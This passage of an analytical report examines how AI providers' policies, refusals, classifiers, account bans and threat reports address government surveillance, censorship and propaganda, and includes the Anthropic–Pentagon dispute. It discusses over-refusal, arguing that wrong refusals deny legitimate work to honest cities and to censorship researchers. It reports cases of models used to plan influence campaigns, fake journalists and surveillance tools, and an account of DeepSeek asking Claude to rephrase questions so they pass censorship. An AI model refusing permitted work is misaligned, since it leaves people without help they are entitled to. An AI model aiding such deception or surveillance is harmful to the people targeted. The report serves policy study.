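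| DeepSeek | No specific clause | No specific clause | Bans spreading false information and some impersonation | None needed for lawful uses the terms don't mention |

Of the four providers, only Anthropic explicitly bans helping governments censor. Its policy allows ordinary content moderation unless it serves a prohibited purpose, but the ban's phrase "on behalf of a government organization" is hard to apply. Removing insults under a platform's own rules is moderation, and removing posts on a ministry's list is censorship for the government, but a Chinese platform that guesses what the authorities want removed, to avoid a fine, falls somewhere in between. The platform probably uses the same software for all three kinds of removal.

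Anthropic's rules on political influence mainly ban deception, including planting material for chatbots to find while hiding its source. That tactic could matter where state media already shape chatbots' answers. A ministry that published AI-written praise under its own name would not clearly break these rules. OpenAI also bans some honest persuasion, but its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, which would leave out much government propaganda between elections.

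DeepSeek describes its technology to developers as "neutral" and makes them responsible for how they use it. It bans illegal uses, but mainland Chinese law governs the developer terms, so they would do little to stop a Chinese police force from using the model for lawful censorship. DeepSeek may also review users' behaviour, keep records of suspected illegal activity and report it to the authorities. Where criticism of the government can be a crime, such monitoring can become part of state surveillance.

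The exceptions in providers' usage policies can matter more than the rules. Anthropic may agree different limits with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, so the public policy doesn't show what a particular agency is allowed to do. OpenAI prohibits mass domestic surveillance even for approved customers, but defines it partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, so a programme covering millions of people might be allowed if a law authorised it and set some limits. The definition also covers only people within the government's own jurisdiction, so it does not protect people in other countries. Anthropic likewise supports lawful foreign intelligence work.

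### Refusals and monitoring

Providers train models to refuse some requests and run separate classifiers that can block an answer. A refusal comes before any harm, but the model can base it only on the conversation. A request to name the people in a photograph of a protest reveals its purpose, but a reporter, a protester and a censor might all ask for the same translation of a slogan.

Monitoring can detect patterns across many requests. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of developers' requests, followed by manual checks on projects that keep looking suspicious. Anthropic may warn users, slow their access, suspend them or close their accounts.

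A provider that looks for rare cases gets mostly false alarms, as the police do, but checking whole accounts works much better than checking single requests. Suppose its classifier catches 90 percent of requests for state surveillance and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other requests. If errors were independent, an innocent account with 100 requests would have about a one in 14 million chance of getting five false flags, while an account with 100 surveillance requests would get about 90 flags.

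The classifier's errors are rarely independent, though. A human rights group that studies police software will use the same words as the police every day, so the classifier may flag it repeatedly. Monitoring also requires the provider to read or store text that customers consider private, and a government may later demand that text.

These measures all work less well on a classified government network, where the provider may see little or nothing of what users do. For high-risk deployments of this kind, OpenAI wants government overseers to have access, along with audit logs or misuse classifiers where the risk justifies them. The safeguard then depends on officials who are independent of the agency using the model.

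### A city asks for sentiment analysis

A city government might upload 200,000 public posts about a new bus network and ask a model to sort them into positive, negative and neutral. Planners could use the labels to fix an unpopular route, but a police unit could also use them to list the mayor's critics.

| Fact | Points towards helping | Points towards refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Transport department | Police intelligence unit, or a contractor that won't name its client |
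| Data | Text with names removed | Account names, locations or phone numbers |
| Output | Percentages for each route | A ranked list of critics |
| Use | Changing the timetable | Home visits, removal orders or a watch list |
| Setting | Residents can complain safely | The city has jailed people for their posts |

Anthropic's policy would probably allow the transport department's version, because it permits aggregated or anonymised analysis that doesn't serve a prohibited purpose. The list of critics would break the policy's ban on monitoring people's online activities without consent. OpenAI would treat the list as unauthorised profiling if it contained private or sensitive information, and would require approval for any police use. Google's ban on monitoring people without consent also seems to rule out the list, but its policy gives less guidance on aggregated data. DeepSeek has no clause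 on sentiment analysis, so whether either use is allowed would depend mostly on the law.

Whether a model's output identifies individuals is often better evidence of surveillance than which agency the customer is, because planners rarely need to know who wrote a complaint. A police force might want to know whether residents feel safe on night buses, and a transport department might pass complainants' names to the mayor's office.

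Providers often have to decide without knowing all the facts. Let *B* be the benefit of helping an honest customer, *H* the harm of helping a repressive one, and *q* the chance that this customer is repressive. Helping does more good than harm on average when

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the provider should help only when *q* is below 1 percent. If it produces only percentages, from data with the names removed, the harm might fall to four times the benefit, and the limit would rise to 20 percent. Offering this narrower version is therefore usually better than a full answer or a refusal. The provider should also leave out very small groups, since a figure for a street with three posts could identify the people who wrote them.

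Refusing too often also does harm. Suppose 1,000 cities make such requests, ten of them for repression, and the provider's safeguards stop nine of those ten but also refuse 5 percent of the others. About 50 honest cities would get no help. Reading 200,000 posts by hand at five seconds each would take each city 278 hours and cost about $5,600 at $20 an hour, or about $278,000 for all 50. Most would probably skip the work or use a less careful provider. Wrong refusals can do more damage to journalists and researchers who study censorship, because they need to process the same material a censor would.

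### Bans and threat reports

When providers find organised misuse, they usually ban the accounts and sometimes publish what they found. OpenAI's February 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes accounts from China that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that would serve China's interest by monitoring Western social media for discussion of protests. OpenAI's investigators believed the tool ran on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. If so, the operators could keep using that model for monitoring after the ban ended their access to ChatGPT.

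In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for a plan for a "probe" to search social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would use transport bookings and police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs. These requests are evidence of what officials or their contractors wanted, but they don't show that either system was built.

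Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial influence service that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for clients with different political aims. The service used Claude to write posts and to decide when the accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. None of the content went viral. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by training on its answers. It said DeepSeek had asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms that would pass censorship, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid forbidden topics.

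OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found evidence of this when the user later returned for help editing status reports.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published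 or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written social media comments drew little attention. Both campaigns therefore got further by passing as trusted institutions than by posting many comments.

Banning an account interrupts the user's work. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them. A provider can do more by telling social media platforms what it found, because the platforms can then remove the fake accounts and the operation loses the followers they had gained. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, which matters when it has mistaken a researcher for a censor.

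### How much misuse the reports could reveal

No provider publishes an estimate of the misuse it misses, so nobody knows what share its threat reports reveal. The share is at most

*m* × *d* × *p*

where *m* is the share of misuse that takes place on services whose providers monitor for it and publish reports, *d* the share of that misuse they detect, and *p* the share of detected cases they publish. If half of all misuse took place on such services, and they detected 40 percent of it and published half of what they found, their reports would reveal 10 percent. If open-weight models and state systems accounted for 80 percent of misuse, the figure would drop to 4 percent. Even perfect detection and full publication could never reveal more than *m*.

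OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks misusing its models since February 2024, about two a month. That total includes scams and cyberattacks as well as surveillance and propaganda. It doesn't show whether misuse is rare or common, because the share of networks that OpenAI detects is unknown.

Comparing separate investigations would give a better estimate of how many influence campaigns exist. Suppose an AI provider finds 20 campaigns and a social media company finds 30, with six on both lists. The provider found a fifth of the social media company's campaigns. If the two searches were independent, it found about a fifth of all campaigns, so the total would be about 100. However, companies pass each other tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate would also miss campaigns that used a private model on a domestic platform,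 because neither company would see them.

The published cases are also a biased sample. Investigators find careless operators more easily than careful ones, and American companies may look harder for Chinese, Russian and Iranian campaigns than for those of their own government or its allies. Counting cases by country is therefore a poor way to judge which governments misuse AI most.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

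The most public test of a provider's refusal came from Anthropic's own government. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported that three civilian agencies, the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE, already felt held back by Anthropic's ban on surveillance.

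In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to drop them. Amodei refused on 26 February.

In his statement that day, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow this. He also wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to meet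 defence needs. He thought it contradictory to treat Claude as both a danger and a necessity.

The government carried out the first threat. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how President Donald Trump and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

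The case split in two because Hegseth had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. One challenge went to a district court in California, and the other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, MeriTalk reported. She described the government's record as "slim". Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

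The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, explains that the second law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that its good intentions did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

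The department had also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had written that the company never objected to particular operations. But according to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns about the role of its technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That gave the department some reason to worry about interruptions, though it did not prove that Anthropic would cause one.

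In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought that "manipulate" in this law meant deliberate deception, not open enforcement of a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. For now, the California ruling blocks one designation and the other remains in force, so the department can keep removing Claude from its systems.

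The government has a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials answerable to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. An army can't easily plan around software whose limits a private company may change. But the department could have dealt with that risk by buying from someone else. The label also punished the company for declining, which may discourage other suppliers from setting their own limits.

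OpenAI did reach an agreement with the department, and says it has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026) lists contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The department thus accepted limits that sound much like the ones it had rejected. The difference may lie in the definitions. Amodei objected to some surveillance that is currently legal, whereas OpenAI's later definition centres on collection that is unauthorised or unconstrained. Under that definition, bulk analysis of purchased location records could be banned or allowed, depending on the rules the government had written for itself.

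### Where a provider's control ends

A provider can't monitor or cut off a model that someone else runs. A licence can forbid certain uses, and one DeepSeek licence bans military use, according to ConductAtlas, but the company has no practical way to see whether an army has downloaded the model. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind them.

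The practical delay for censorship may be shorter than three months. Small models can already sort posts and summarise phone transcripts, and can persuade people after extra training, so a state that loses access to the best model may still do these tasks as well as before. The gap between models matters more for long, difficult jobs such as joining incompatible police databases, where the best models may need only days to finish work that a weak contractor can't do at all.

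The purpose of those jobs is also the hardest to recognise. Most of a surveillance system is ordinary software, and an engineer who asks why a database is slow may be working for a hospital or a secret police force. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to programmers. A provider can look for other signs, such as the names of data fields or the client's identity, but it will sometimes help with part of a system it would have refused to build.

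Governments also have power over providers. China, for example, vets chatbots and blocks ChatGPT. A government that licenses AI services could make access to its citizens' data a condition of doing business. Even the United States, which has far more legal checks than China, threatened to compel Anthropic. A company can leave a foreign market, as Sandvine left Pakistan, but it can't easily leave the country where its staff and computers are.

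States with enough money can also build their own systems, and several have. A refusal by an American company mainly affects which supplier China uses.

### Delay, cost and exposure

Supporters of safeguards can accept all these limits and still argue that it is worthwhile to delay a system, make it more expensive or expose it. The case for delay looks weakest, because governments take years to buy and connect surveillance systems, and a three-month gap between models could have no effect on the schedule. Delay matters more in a crisis. If a government wanted to identify protesters this week and had no system of its own, a provider's refusal might delay it until after the protest had ended.

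The added cost of losing access to a hosted model depends on the government. If it hired 20 engineers at $50,000 a year each to run an open-weight model instead, their wages would come to $1 million a year, or 1 percent of the $100 million assumed earlier for a full system of targeted control. Chips would add more, though the government would save what it had been paying for tokens. China could easily afford this. A poor government may have the money but not the engineers, and would then have to find another supplier, which may demand influence or data in return.

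Exposure seems to be the strongest of the three. The October 2025 report revealed an attempt to build a warning system aimed at Uyghurs, and the Takaichi case showed the link between a propaganda campaign and the police. Information like this lets platforms remove accounts, warns the people targeted and gives other governments grounds for sanctions. But it is available only while operators use a service that someone outside their government monitors, and each ban makes a private model more attractive to them. A provider that waits before banning an account may learn more, but it risks helping the operation in the meantime.

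The effect of a refusal also depends on what other providers do. Anthropic could keep Claude out of a domestic surveillance programme, but it couldn't stop the department from hiring a company with looser definitions. A law would bind every supplier and cover open-weight models that the agency runs itself. Both companies have either asked for more of the rules to come from legislation or pointed to gaps in it. One gap is that agencies can buy Americans' location records without a warrant, and only Congress or the courts can close it for every agency.
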